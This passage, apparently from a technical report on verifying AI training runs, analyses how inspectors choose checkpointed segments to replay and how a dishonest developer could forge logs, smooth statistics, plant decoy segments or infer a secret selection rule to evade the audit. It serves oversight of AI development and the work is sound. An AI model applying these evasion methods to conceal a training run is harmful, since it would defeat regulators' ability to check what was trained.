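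A flag's usefulness also depends on segment length. The K2 team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps long-term. If an inspector had only those, the largest model's main training would have 90 segments, averaging 1.7 spikes each. Most segments might then contain a spike, in which case the flag would do little to narrow the search.

### Who controls the numbers

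The developer writes the log, so the inspector has to consider how easily it could have falsified each signal.

| Signal | Where the value comes from | What the inspector can confirm without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Computed by the inspector from committed checkpoints | The whole value |
| Loss | Reported by the developer | The loss at each checkpoint |
| Gradient norm | Reported by the developer | Recent norms, from the saved optimizer state |
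| Restart | Reported by the developer | Its timing, if outside records exist |

The weight change is the hardest to misreport. A cheater can still choose false checkpoints that lie close together, but those checkpoints must pass other tests. The inspector can check the logged loss by running a checkpoint on some of the declared data. This doesn't confirm the losses logged between checkpoints, so a developer could erase a brief spike from the log, or invent one, without changing any weights.

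The optimizer state provides a partial check on the logged gradient norms. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and the sum of these averages is a running average of the squared gradient norm after clipping. With the settings used for K2-Horizon, the latest step counts for 5% and each earlier step for 0.95 times as much as the one after it. If the logged norm is steady at 0.3, the sum should be about 0.09. One concealed step with a norm of 1, ten steps before the checkpoint, would raise the sum to about 0.117. The same step a hundred steps before the checkpoint would raise it by only 0.0003. The check takes almost no computation, but it covers only the end of each segment, and a forger who invents the optimizer state can make it agree with the log.

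An inspector can check restarts against records kept by third parties. The K2 team copied its checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, for example, and a storage provider's upload times could confirm when a run stopped and resumed. Third-party records can also explain odd values. When Mellum2's training moved to a different cluster, one of the logged losses shifted because of how the software summed it, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The operators of the two clusters could confirm the move.

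### Checks on every segment

Some checks need so little computing that an inspector can run them on all 1,000 segments, and a few can expose a false segment without any replay. The simplest uses only hashes to check that each segment's final weights match the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final weights match the submitted model. *SciCheck* points out that without this check, a cheater could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The developer should hash weights and optimizer state separately, because honest developers sometimes keep one and discard the other, as the K2 team did between the two main phases of its largest run.

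Adam also limits how far any single weight can travel. Write β₁ for the fraction of the running average gradient that survives each step, and β₂ for the same fraction of the squared gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, one Adam step can move a weight by at most

learning rate × (1 − β₁) ÷ √[(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)]

K2-Horizon used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which limits each weight's movement in one step to 1.17 times the learning rate. Weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights at each step, adds a little more. The limit also requires a saved optimizer state that real gradients could have produced, which the inspector can check in the same way. At the largest model's peak learning rate of 0.00014, no weight can move more than about 0.041 in 250 steps. If a weight moved further, the declared settings can't be true, whatever the data.

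The inspector should apply this limit to each weight separately. Suppose a developer splices two unrelated models whose weights have mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The typical difference between matching weights is then 0.028, so the total distance between the models stays within the limit. But about 15% of the individual weights differ by more than 0.041, and any one of them exposes the splice. The limit becomes tighter as the learning rate falls and looser as segments get longer. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints, it would be about 0.8, which is too loose to be very useful. A cheater can also stay within the limit by inserting invented checkpoints.

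The memorisation test that Choi and colleagues devised can expose those checkpoints. A model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on comparable data it hasn't, and they measure this for each training example:

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example

In a GPT-2 run with 18 segments, average memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint at the end of that segment and then faded. Published models with up to a billion weights showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger ones. The pattern appeared to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

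To check the declared data order, the inspector calculates how much the model's memorisation of each example rose between a segment's opening and closing checkpoints. If the segment's declared data had nothing to do with its training, memorisation would rise by more than the whole dataset's median for about half the declared examples. The chance of this happening by luck for at least 70 out of 100 examples is about 1 in 25,000.

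A related calculation gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It starts from the rise in memorisation that 10% of held-out examples fail to reach. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so 10% of them should also fall short. If only 2% of the segment's examples do, the developer skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of the data. Using 1% of the training data and 20 random seeds, Choi and colleagues could consistently distinguish honest segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data. A high upper bound shows only that the developer may have skipped a lot, so Choi and colleagues would use it to flag the segment for replay.

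The test fails against undeclared additions, because the inspector can't measure memorisation of data they don't know about. It showed no difference in the experiments with extra text and code. A forger might also train each invented checkpoint briefly on the declared data to restore the expected memorisation. Choi and colleagues think this extra training might show up in the weight changes, but they did not test this.

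Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as training did, which equals about 13 replays in the worked example. If that compute has to come from the replay budget, the inspector has 37 replays left, and the chance that a uniform draw finds at least one of ten fabrications drops from 40.3% to 31.5%. The tests are worth that reduction if the inspector expects invented checkpoints or skipped data, but not if the likely offence is undeclared data.

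### Comparing a run with a reference run

Scores based on local medians can miss undeclared data if a developer adds it to every segment, because all the weight changes rise together and none stands out. SciCheck avoids this by comparing the submitted run with one that the verifier carries out independently, under the same declared settings but on 30% of the training data.

Both parties record at least 14 statistics at each step, including the loss, the gradient norm, the size of the weight change and the gradient norm of each layer. A neural network learns the patterns in the verifier's record and then measures what share of the submitted steps look abnormal. A second check uses a quantity called the effective signal, computed over all the entries of a gradient:

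effective signal = mean² ÷ (mean² + variance)

The effective signal measures how far the entries agree in sign rather than cancel out. If a cheater reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries, the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run. Reversing 10% of the entries leaves 64%, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects a run whose average effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's. It also checks for statistics that the developer copied from one epoch to the next, and replays ten randomly chosen segments.

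The tests covered three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights each. The full system caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted labels and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs on any one kind of network. The ten replays alone matched the full system on two kinds of network and slightly outperformed it on the third, where the effective-signal check had added false accusations.

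The statistical checks did poorly without replays. The developers graded them by F1, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that rejects every run would have scored 0.40 here. After tuning, the checks scored between 0.43 and 0.61. They rejected 5% to 10% of honest runs on average when applied to new reference runs.

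No statistical detector could reliably distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones. The simulated forger trained honestly for part of the run, then made up the remaining statistics by copying those from the last genuine epoch and adding a little noise. The best detector scored the fabricated run higher than the honest one in 56% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the forger had committed the same checkpoint at both ends of every skipped segment, so an inspector who compared the committed checkpoints would have found zero weight change in those segments without replaying anything. This is a good reason to prioritize weight changes over statistics that the developer reports, though a more careful forger would vary the checkpoints.

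SciCheck's reference run requires too much computation for the inspector in the worked example. Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, which would be worthwhile only if one reference run could serve many submissions with the same settings. A reference run is also unnecessary for finding fraud that affects every segment. In these experiments, reversed gradients and corrupted labels altered every step, and every replay of an affected segment failed.

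## Selecting by suspicion: what it catches and what it misses

After scoring every segment for suspicion, the inspector has to choose 50 to replay. The obvious choice is the 50 with the highest scores, but the inspector can also draw segments at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. A more random selection is harder for a cheater to predict.

### Turning scores into a selection

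Under top-Q selection, the inspector replays the Q highest-scoring segments from each epoch. If the run in the worked example had ten epochs of 100 segments, a Q of 5 would use all 50 replays. A run that passes through its data only once has a single epoch, so the inspector replays the top 50 segments of the whole run. The scores fully determine which segments are replayed, so the segment ranked 51st has no chance of being selected.

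With such a sharp cut-off, a few extreme scores can push moderate ones out of the selection. Segment 640 in the worked example scored 7.9, well above the threshold of 5. But in the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, which was honest training, half of the loss spikes peaked above about 17. In a run with many spikes of that size, segment 640 could easily fall outside the top 50, and the inspector would never replay it.

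A second method makes each segment's inclusion probability proportional to its score:

inclusion probability = 50 × segment's score ÷ sum of all scores

Suppose every flagged segment in the example scores 8 and every unflagged one scores 1. The scores add up to 1,700, so a flagged segment has a 23.5% chance of being in the sample and an unflagged one has a 2.9% chance. If one honest spike had a score of 950, about the highest in the K2-Horizon run, the formula would give its segment a "probability" of 18. The inspector would have to cap this at 1 and share the other 49 replays among the remaining segments. The inspector should also add a small constant to every score, because a segment that matched its local median on every signal would otherwise score zero and never be sampled.

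The third method is a quota. The inspector reserves a fixed number of replays for flagged segments and picks among them at random with equal probability, so a flagged segment scoring 7.9 is as likely to be replayed as one scoring 950. Xia and colleagues use a quota, but they flag a fixed fraction of the steps, the highest-ranked ones, so a smooth run has as many flags as a rough one of the same length. The auditor draws from this group only after the provider has sealed its records. The provider can work out which steps are in the group but not which ones the auditor will pick.

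A quota can be any share of the budget. To see how selecting by suspicion works by itself, we can set the quota to the whole budget and draw all 50 replays at random from the 100 flagged segments.

### Lift

Let N be the number of segments, n the number of replays and k the number of fabricated segments. The inclusion probabilities of all N segments add up to n, so their average is n/N. The inclusion probabilities of the k fabricated segments add up to the number of fabrications the inspector will replay on average. If we call that number E, their average is E/k, and

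lift = (E/k) ÷ (n/N) = E ÷ (kn/N)

Uniform selection replays kn/N fabrications on average, which is 0.5 in the worked example. A policy's lift is therefore the expected number of fabrications it replays divided by the expected number under uniform selection with the same budget.

When all the replays come at random from a flagged group, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose M segments carry a flag and m of those are fabricated. Each flagged segment has an inclusion probability of n/M, so E is mn/M. The budget n then cancels out:

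lift = (m/k) ÷ (M/N)

This is the share of fabricated segments that are flagged, divided by the share of all segments that are flagged. It is 80% ÷ 10% = 8 for the crude cheater and zero for the adaptive cheater.

A lift of 8 means that the inspector replays four of the crude cheater's fabrications on average. The chance of missing all eight flagged ones is

50/100 × 49/99 × … × 43/93 = 0.003

so the inspector finds at least one with probability 99.7%, compared with 40.3% for uniform selection. The inspector could also save most of the budget. Six replays drawn from the flagged segments find a fabrication about as often as 50 uniform ones, and 31 are enough for a 95% chance, which takes 258 under uniform selection.

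The table compares the policies at 50 replays each. The figures for the proportional rule are based on the scores of 8 and 1 and on selecting each segment independently, with probability proportional to its score, so the number of replays under that rule varies around 50.

| Policy | Crude cheater: lift | Crude cheater: chance of detection | Adaptive cheater: lift | Adaptive cheater: chance of detection |
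|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 40.3% | 1 | 40.3% |
| Proportional to score | 3.9 | 89.0% | 0.6 | 25.8% |
| 50 random flagged segments | 8 | 99.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 50 scores | 0 to 16 | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0% |

An inspector who replays the 50 segments with the highest scores is sure to find any of the crude cheater's eight flagged fabrications that rank among them. But if enough honest segments score higher that all eight rank between 51st and 100th, the inspector finds none of them, however often they repeat the audit.

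The lift also depends on how many flags honest training triggers. Suppose the crude cheater's eight fabrications are still flagged, but the run has 400 flagged segments instead of 100. (The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model had 403 loss spikes in its final run.) The lift falls to 2, and 50 random flagged replays find a fabrication with probability 66%. This is still better than uniform selection, but by much less, even though the cheater has done nothing differently.

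### The joined-run experiment

The best experimental case for top-Q selection comes from Jia and colleagues, who score a segment by its weight change alone. They expected honest changes to be small, because a trainer who takes large steps tends to overshoot. They expected a forger's changes to be larger, because someone trying to recreate a training history with little computing might train briefly at a high learning rate or leave a gap between two unrelated records. They also thought a forger's errors would be easier to detect in large changes. A verifier who replays only Q segments per epoch also saves a lot of computing.

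These are reasons to expect that a forger who is saving effort will leave some large weight changes. They don't show that every false segment has one, which a verifier who replays only the segments with large changes has to assume.

To test the rule, they acted as a thief who has stolen a finished model and needs to fake its training history. They first trained a model on each of two standard image-recognition datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 small training pictures each. Each model trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They then trained the finished model for one more epoch to get a genuine record of the end of a run, and trained a new model from random weights for a while to get a genuine record of a beginning. When they joined the two records, every step in the log was real except the jump from one model to the other.

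They compared that jump with the largest honest update for beginnings of different lengths, and the jump was much larger every time. It was about as large as the distance between two models that separate parties had trained from scratch, as one would expect, since the two halves were unrelated. They concluded that a verifier who replays only the largest update of each epoch would find the forgery.

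That takes 200 of the 78,000 steps. If the verifier picked 200 steps at random, the chance of including the jump would be 200/78,000, or 1 in 390. Top-Q selection therefore has a lift of 390 here, the highest any rule could reach with that budget.

Uniform selection does worst in cases such as a run of 1,000 segments with a single false segment, located at a join. Replaying 50 segments chosen uniformly finds it 5% of the time. If the false segment is one of 100 flagged, replaying 50 of those at random finds it 50% of the time, and top-Q selection always finds it if it ranks in the top 50.

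However, the experiment favoured the rule. The log contained a checkpoint for every step, so the verifier compared the jump with single honest updates. Large language-model runs have hundreds or thousands of steps between checkpoints, so honest training moves the weights further in each segment, while the jump stays about the same size. The jump would still stand out in many runs, but by less. The simulated thief also did nothing to hide the join, so the result applies only to crude cheating.

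### Why it fails against an adaptive cheater

In the worked example, an inspector who replays 50 flagged segments catches none of the adaptive cheater's ten fabrications, because all ten are among the 900 unflagged segments. Even with 100 replays, enough to check every flagged segment, the inspector would still miss them.

Lift depends on the share of fabricated segments that carry a flag, and a cheater can influence that share because the inspector computes the scores from a log that the developer wrote, checkpoints included. If fabricated segments carry flags as often as honest ones, the lift is 1 and the scores are useless. An honest developer has no reason to hide a rough stretch of training, whereas a careful cheater makes the fabricated segments look smooth. The fabricated segments can then have fewer flags than the honest ones, in which case the lift falls below 1 and following the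 scores leads the inspector away from the fraud.

Making the developer commit to the log before the draw doesn't prevent this, since the developer can smooth the log before committing. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that sealing the records in their own system locks the ranking but can't stop a provider from reporting deliberately smoothed values.

Scores that the cheater can't influence would only partly help. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how a customer can check that a cloud provider really ran the agreed language model. The verifier chooses which layers to check by ranking them with a score that the provider can't influence, because it is computed from the agreed model's own weights. But a provider who knows the ranking, and knows that the verifier checks only the top of it, could still tamper with lower-ranked layers. The paper's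 guarantee against wrong outputs therefore depends on how the verifier distributes its checks, and the same would be true when checking training segments.

A clean result on 50 replayed segments is evidence about the other 950 only if a fabricated segment would have had a fair chance of being in the sample. A uniform draw gives it that chance whatever the log looks like. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the run contains ten fabricated segments. After 50 clean uniform replays, that should fall to 6.2%. After 50 clean replays of flagged segments, it should fall to 0.03% if any cheater would have been the crude one in the example. If any cheater would have been the adaptive one, it should stay at 10%, because the replays would have been clean either way. The inspector can't tell from the replays which case applies.

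When Jia and colleagues proposed top-Q selection, they acknowledged that a cheater who knows Q, or who faces a verifier with a small Q, may be able to get past the check. The remedies they suggest include some random replays. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including all seven people who had proposed the rule, took the role of a cheater who knew it and defeated it in all their tests.

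In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write that existing criteria for telling honest training records from forged ones rest on intuition and observation. They add that nobody has fixed the weakness earlier researchers found in replay-based schemes. That weakness also involves forgeries that pass the replay, which no selection rule can fix. Their paper concerns disputes over model ownership, where the cheater is a thief. A developer hiding a run is a stronger opponent, so there is little reason to expect the same criteria to do better in an inspection.

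The scores also miss some deviations that nobody has tried to disguise. Xia and colleagues planted faults in 200-step fine-tuning runs on a model with 7 billion weights. The flagged group contained 9 of the 15 steps on which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 on which they had skipped an update. The second result is no better than chance, since a random tenth of the steps would typically contain one or two of any 15.

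They also measured how this affects the time an audit takes, using a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights. For each policy, they set the number of samples to give the auditor at least a 90% chance of picking a faulty step directly, and timed complete audits. Compared with uniform sampling, their policy cut the median time by 49% and 67% in two cases with altered learning rates. When five skipped updates all fell outside the flagged group, it took 38% longer, because the auditor needed extra samples to make up for those drawn from the flagged group, which contained no faults.

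Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of where the faults were to set those sample sizes. An auditor in a real case doesn't know this, so they can't tell in advance whether selecting by suspicion will save time or waste it. The savings still show that suspicion is useful against some departures from the declared training, including plain mistakes. A developer who accidentally sets the wrong learning rate isn't trying to evade detection and may well leave a visible sign in the log.

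### Keeping the rule secret

An adaptive cheater has to know or guess what the inspector looks for, so one countermeasure is to keep that secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning and model outputs from a provider that won't reveal its model, attributes much of the deterrent effect of spot checks to uncertainty, because the cheater has to tamper before learning which parts of the computation the client will verify. Top-Q selection removes this uncertainty for anyone who knows the rule, but keeping the rule secret might restore it.

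Shavit makes the same case for inspections of large training runs, which he compares to nuclear inspectors' use of undisclosed methods. He suggests that even if no test is provably reliable, the risk of failing an unexpected one may deter developers from cheating.

Suppose the cheater in the worked example is the crude one with probability p and otherwise the adaptive one, who has worked out the selection rule. Replaying 50 flagged segments finds a fabrication with probability 0.997 × p, while uniform selection finds one with probability 40.3% in either case. Selecting by suspicion alone is therefore better only if p is above about 40%.

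There are several reasons to doubt that keeping the exact formula or threshold secret helps much. Any engineer would check for large weight changes, loss spikes and odd gradient norms, and published papers recommend these signals. A cheater who can keep all of them looking ordinary doesn't need to know the formula or threshold. Secrecy is much more useful for a test that the cheater hasn't thought of, as the memorisation test might have been before Choi and colleagues published it. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because nuclear work can leave physical traces that the operator fails to remove, whereas the developer writes the training log and can revise it until committing to it.

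A developer can also infer the selection rule from the replays. Under Shavit's proposal, the developer runs the verification on the trusted cluster. A developer who supplies the material for 50 replays knows which segments the inspector chose. If all 50 are among the 100 with the most unusual log entries, the developer can rule out a uniform draw, which would produce that result less than once in 10^50 audits. A proportional rule is almost as easy to spot. With the scores assumed earlier, about 23 or 24 of the 50 replays would be of flagged segments, compared with an average of five under a uniform draw. A developer could therefore learn from a single inspection what to avoid in its next run, and developers could share what they learned.

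The inspector could hide which segments it selects by having the developer load the entire log into the cluster and making the selection there. For a large model, this would mean moving about a thousand checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. The developer would also have to trust a cluster running selection code it wasn't allowed to read, which would be hard for a rival state to accept.

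Secrecy also makes it harder to hold the inspector to account. In the election audits described earlier, officials publish the seed so that anyone can repeat the draw. A developer who can't see the rule can't tell whether the inspector followed it or singled the developer out. An inspector could commit to the rule by publishing its hash before the audit and reveal the rule afterward, but it would then no longer be secret in later audits.

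Xia and colleagues avoid these problems by giving up secrecy. They register the scoring rule, the size of the flagged group and the sampling budget before training begins, and keep only the random draw unpredictable. The draw needs no lasting secret, since each audit can use a new seed and revealing it afterward does no harm. The inspector can therefore usefully keep only an extra test or two secret, and it would be unwise to let the whole budget depend on them.

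### Counting the cost of disguise

The other reply is that a cheater who knows the selection rule still has to do work to get around it. Jia and colleagues relied on this when they required forgery to take at least as much work as honest training, even if the forgery passes only because the verifier didn't check the segments that would have exposed it. If a scheme met that requirement, a contractor paid to train a model would save nothing by faking the job.

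In the worked example, a trainer who fakes ten of 1,000 segments saves at most 1% of the run's computing. If making the false segments look ordinary takes more than ten segments' worth of computing, an honest run uses less. A suspicion score could be worth having even if it never led the inspector to a fabrication, because it would increase the computing needed to fabricate segments.

Nobody has established how much computation disguise must take. Jia and colleagues stated a requirement, but for one family of forgeries, those that work backwards from the final weights, they only conjectured the minimum. An inspector would need a lower limit that applied to every method of disguise, including unpublished ones.

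Such a limit would also have to be very high to stop the developer Shavit has in mind, who would pay double to hide a forbidden run. In the worked example, paying double would buy another 1,000 segments' worth of computing, or 100 for each of the ten false segments. Honest training wouldn't produce the model this developer wants, so the developer doesn't compare its cost with the cost of disguise.

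Disguise can also require more false segments, however rich the cheater is. Around segment 640, an ordinary segment moves the weights by about 2.4, and the inspector flags anything above about 2.8. A cheater who has to get between two sets of weights that are 27 apart can do it in one segment, which the inspector will flag. Keeping every segment below 2.8 takes at least ten, because the separate movements can't add up to less than the total distance. With ten, the chance that 50 uniform replays include at least one false segment rises from 5% to 40.3%. The inspector catches the cheater this way only if the false segments fail when replayed.

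The minimum of ten applies only to gaps in the weights. A developer who trains on undeclared data may be able to keep the weight change ordinary by leaving out some of the declared data, in which case the number of false segments need not rise.

Whether the extra false segments help the inspector also depends on which segments the inspector replays. If all 50 replays go to flagged segments, spreading the jump over ten ordinary-looking segments reduces the chance of detection from about 50% to zero, because the inspector replays none of the ten. To detect this kind of cheating, the inspector has to replay some segments that look normal.

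## Setting the mix of uniform and weighted selection

Jia and colleagues concede that a cheater might get past top-Q selection by training with a very large learning rate for part of every epoch, which produces Q or more huge but genuine weight changes. The verifier then replays only these decoys, all of which pass, and never reaches the false segment. They suggest using a larger Q, replaying some random segments as well, and periodically checking the model's performance, which such large updates would probably damage.

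A larger Q helps only until the cheater adds more decoys, and it rarely reaches a false segment that ranks near the bottom. Checking each checkpoint's performance on held-out data takes little computing and makes decoys harder to hide. Dividing the weight change by the learning rate, as in the scores described earlier, also weakens the trick, because a high learning rate no longer produces a high score by itself. But a fabricated segment that looks ordinary, in a model that performs well, would escape all three measures. The inspector needs random replays to have a chance of finding it, and Jia and colleagues don't suggest how many.

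### The uniform floor

Suppose the inspector draws u of the n replays uniformly from all N segments and chooses the rest by suspicion. The uniform floor is then u/N. The average inclusion probability of the fabricated segments can't be below it, and the average over all segments is n/N, so

lift ≥ (u/N) ÷ (n/N) = u/n

The lift can therefore never fall below the share of replays chosen uniformly. If half of the replays are uniform, even the best-informed cheater can't push the lift below 0.5. The adaptive cheater pushed it to zero when selection was purely suspicion-weighted.

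The floor also limits how much detection the inspector can lose. In the worked example, 25 uniform replays find at least one of ten fabrications with probability 22.5%, wherever the cheater has put them. With 50 uniform replays the probability is 40.3%, so the inspector loses at most about 18 percentage points. Halving the number of uniform replays preserves more than half of the chance of detection because the first 25 add more to it than the next 25.

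This limit on the loss holds only if the uniform part is a simple random draw, because a cheater can plan around segments drawn at fixed intervals. The uniform part also gives weak protection against a developer who needs only one false segment, since 25 uniform replays may have as little as a 2.5% chance of finding it.

### What each split finds

The worked example is simpler if the inspector takes the uniform part from the 900 unflagged segments only, since the other replays already cover the flagged ones. Suppose 25 replays go to each group. The crude cheater escapes only if the replays miss all eight of its flagged fabrications and both of its unflagged ones:

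chance of escape = (75/100 × 74/99 × … × 68/93) × (875/900 × 874/899) = 0.091 × 0.945 = 0.086

The inspector therefore catches the crude cheater with probability 91.4%. The adaptive cheater has all ten fabrications among the unflagged segments and escapes with probability 875/900 × 874/899 × … × 866/891 = 0.753, which leaves a 24.7% chance of detection. The same calculation for other splits gives:

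| Replays of flagged segments | Replays of other segments | Uniform floor | Crude cheater: chance of detection | Adaptive cheater: chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 5.0% | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| 15 | 35 | 3.9% | 76.1% | 32.9% |
| 25 | 25 | 2.8% | 91.4% | 24.7% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.1% | 98.7% | 10.6% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

With five flagged replays, every segment has the same 5% chance of being replayed, so the result is almost the same as a simple random draw from the whole run.

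Moving the first ten replays to the flagged group raises the chance of catching the crude cheater by 35 points and lowers the chance of catching the adaptive one by 7. Moving the last ten raises the first chance by 1 point and lowers the second by 11. The gains shrink because an extra replay matters only when all the others have missed. Each additional flagged replay removes 8% to 15% of the crude cheater's remaining chance of escape, so ten more replays help much more when that chance is 59% than when it is 1.3%. The losses against the adaptive cheater grow slightly with each shift for the same reason, since each unflagged replay matters more when fewer remain.

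By replaying more segments, an inspector can keep the full protection of uniform selection and still have a good chance of catching the crude cheater. With 25 flagged replays and 45 others, the chance of catching the adaptive cheater returns to 40.3%, and the chance of catching the crude cheater is 91.8%. These 70 replays repeat 7% of the training instead of 5%. A uniform draw of 70 would catch either cheater with probability 51.8%, so using flags still lowers the chance of catching a cheater who avoids them.

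Drawing at random within the flagged group also limits the damage from decoys. Suppose the crude cheater makes 100 honest, unflagged segments look odd enough to be flagged. The flagged group now has 200 segments, of which eight are still fabrications. The inspector who replays 25 segments from each group has a 68% chance of catching this cheater, down from 91%. Under top-Q selection, the same decoys could fill all 50 places and reduce the chance to zero.

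### When a larger flagged share pays

The best split depends on which cheater the inspector expects. Let p be the probability that a cheater, if there is one, is crude. Moving replays to the flagged group improves the average chance of detection if

p × (gain against the crude cheater) > (1 − p) × (loss against the adaptive cheater)

The break-even value of p is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. For the step from 5 to 15 flagged replays, it is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 35.1), or about 17%.

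| Change in flagged replays | Gain against crude cheater (points) | Loss against adaptive cheater (points) | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 35.1 | 7.4 | 17% |
| 15 to 25 | 15.3 | 8.2 | 35% |
| 25 to 40 | 7.2 | 14.0 | 66% |
| 40 to 50 | 1.1 | 10.6 | 91% |

An even split has the best average result of the five when p is between 35% and 66%. An inspector would have to be at least 91% sure that the cheater is crude before giving up the unflagged replays altogether.

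Mixing helps most when the two pure policies perform about equally well. When p is about 40%, uniform selection and selection from the flagged group alone each have an average chance of detection of about 40%. Splitting the budget evenly raises it to 51%, because it uses the most valuable replays of each kind, the first 25 flagged and the first 25 unflagged.

This advantage disappears if the cheater has only one fabricated segment. Each flagged replay then has a 1/100 chance of finding the segment if it is flagged, and each unflagged replay has a 1/900 chance if it isn't. Extra replays add as much as the first, so the break-even probability is 10% for every replay moved. An inspector who cared only about the average result would put all replays into the flagged group when p is above 10% and none when p is below 10%. Some unflagged replays would still be useful in case the estimate of p is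 wrong, but they would lower the average result if it is right.

Inspectors who have no good estimate of p can choose a mix that balances the shortfalls against the two types of cheater. Drawing 20 replays from the flagged group and 30 from the rest catches the crude cheater with probability 85.4%, about 14 points below the best result in the table, and the adaptive cheater with probability 28.9%, about 11 points below uniform selection. Moving many replays from one group to the other makes one of these shortfalls noticeably worse. This is a cautious rule, and an inspector with evidence about likely cheaters should use that evidence instead.

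### How cheaters respond to the split

The break-even calculation treats p as fixed, but the split affects how cheaters behave. With 25 replays drawn from flagged segments and 25 from unflagged ones, a flagged segment has a 25% chance of being replayed and an unflagged one has a 2.8% chance. A developer who learns this has a strong reason to keep fabricated segments from being flagged.

The difference between the two detection columns in the table of splits shows how much a crude cheater gains by becoming adaptive. With five flagged replays, adapting reduces the chance of detection by less than 1 percentage point. With 15 flagged replays the reduction is 43 points, with 25 it is 67, and with 40 it is 88. The more the policy favours flagged segments, the more a cheater gains by disguising the fabrications, and the fewer crude cheaters the inspector should expect.

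Suppose a developer disguises its cheating only if this lowers the chance of detection by more than 50 percentage points. With 15 flagged replays, the developer cheats crudely, and the inspector catches it with probability 76%. With 25 flagged replays, an even split, the developer switches to disguise, and the inspector catches it with probability 25%. The even split would do better than the policy with 15 if the developer cheated crudely under both, but against this developer it does worse than even uniform selection.

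If disguise had no drawbacks, every informed cheater would use it and the probability p would fall to zero. The inspector could then do no better than the uniform draw, as the worst-case proof showed. In practice, some crude cases are likely to remain. Some departures from the declared training are mistakes, which nobody tries to disguise. Some cheaters may lack the skill to make a false segment look ordinary, or may have finished training before the inspector announced the policy. An inspector who mainly wants to catch mistakes can therefore favour flagged segments heavily, but one auditing a capable developer with something to hide should favour them only slightly.

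Inspectors should estimate p for developers who have read the policy and any findings from earlier audits. If most of the cheaters caught one year were crude, that isn't good evidence that most cheaters will be crude the next year, because adaptive cheaters are harder to catch and crude ones can learn.

### How steep the weights should be

The splits above treat all flagged segments alike. An inspector could instead let the inclusion probability rise steadily with suspicion, but would then have to decide how fast it should rise. Press (2009) gave a well-known mathematical answer for airport screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. He considered a population with one wrongdoer, where screeners have an accurate estimate of each person's probability of being that wrongdoer, and asked how often they should pick each person for an extra search.

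His screeners keep no record of whom they have already searched. Let pⱼ be the probability that person j is the wrongdoer and qⱼ the probability that any given search falls on person j. If j is the wrongdoer, it takes 1/qⱼ searches on average to find them, so the overall average is

mean number of searches = sum over everyone of pⱼ/qⱼ

Searching people in proportion to their probability makes every term equal to 1, so the mean number of searches is N, the size of the population. Uniform selection also gives N, so proportional weighting gains nothing over it, because the screeners keep searching the same high-probability innocent people.

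The best rule lies between the two. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of searching from one person to another doesn't change the sum, so pⱼ/qⱼ² must be the same for everyone. The search probability qⱼ should therefore be proportional to the square root of pⱼ. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would be screened three times as often.

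In a variant of the worked example, the run has one false segment, which has an 80% chance of being among the 100 flagged. Each flagged segment then has a 0.8% chance of being the false one, and each unflagged segment has a 0.022% chance. The first probability is 36 times the second, so the square-root rule picks a given flagged segment six times as often as a given unflagged one. To find the false segment, an inspector with no memory would need 1,000 replays on average under uniform selection, 1,000 under proportional weighting and 500 under the square-root rule.

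An inspector can keep a record of which segments they have replayed, so they never need to draw the same one twice. Uniform selection without repeats finds the false segment after about 500 replays on average. Replaying all the flagged segments first, in random order, and then the others takes about 150. Press describes this kind of ordered search as the method of an all-powerful authority that could list the whole population and screen everyone once, starting with the most suspicious. He uses it as a benchmark for settings where such a list isn't feasible. An inspector with 1,000 numbered segments and a record of replays has such a list and can search this way.

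The square-root result therefore doesn't carry over to draws without replacement. If the inspector could trust the probabilities, the best way to find a single false segment with 50 replays would be to replay the 50 most suspicious segments, which is top-Q selection. The reason to choose gentler weights in a training audit is that the cheater can influence the probabilities. Press assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the wrongdoer doesn't change them in response to the screening policy.

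Square-root weighting counts each flagged segment six times as much as an unflagged one. The weights then add up to 1,500, so a budget of 50 puts 20 replays in the flagged group and 30 in the rest, which is the split that roughly balanced the two disappointments. If each flagged segment counts 36 times as much, the split is 40 and 10, and the chance of catching the adaptive cheater falls to 10.6%. Square-root weighting happens to produce a moderate mixture here, but Press's argument about repeated searches isn't a reason to adopt it.

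Press also covers searches that sometimes fail to recognise the wrongdoer. An ordered search then has to return to people it has already checked, and the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible result. This extension has limited use for replay because replaying a segment again in the same way tends to give the same answer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on matching hardware and software, and every one reproduced the original exactly.

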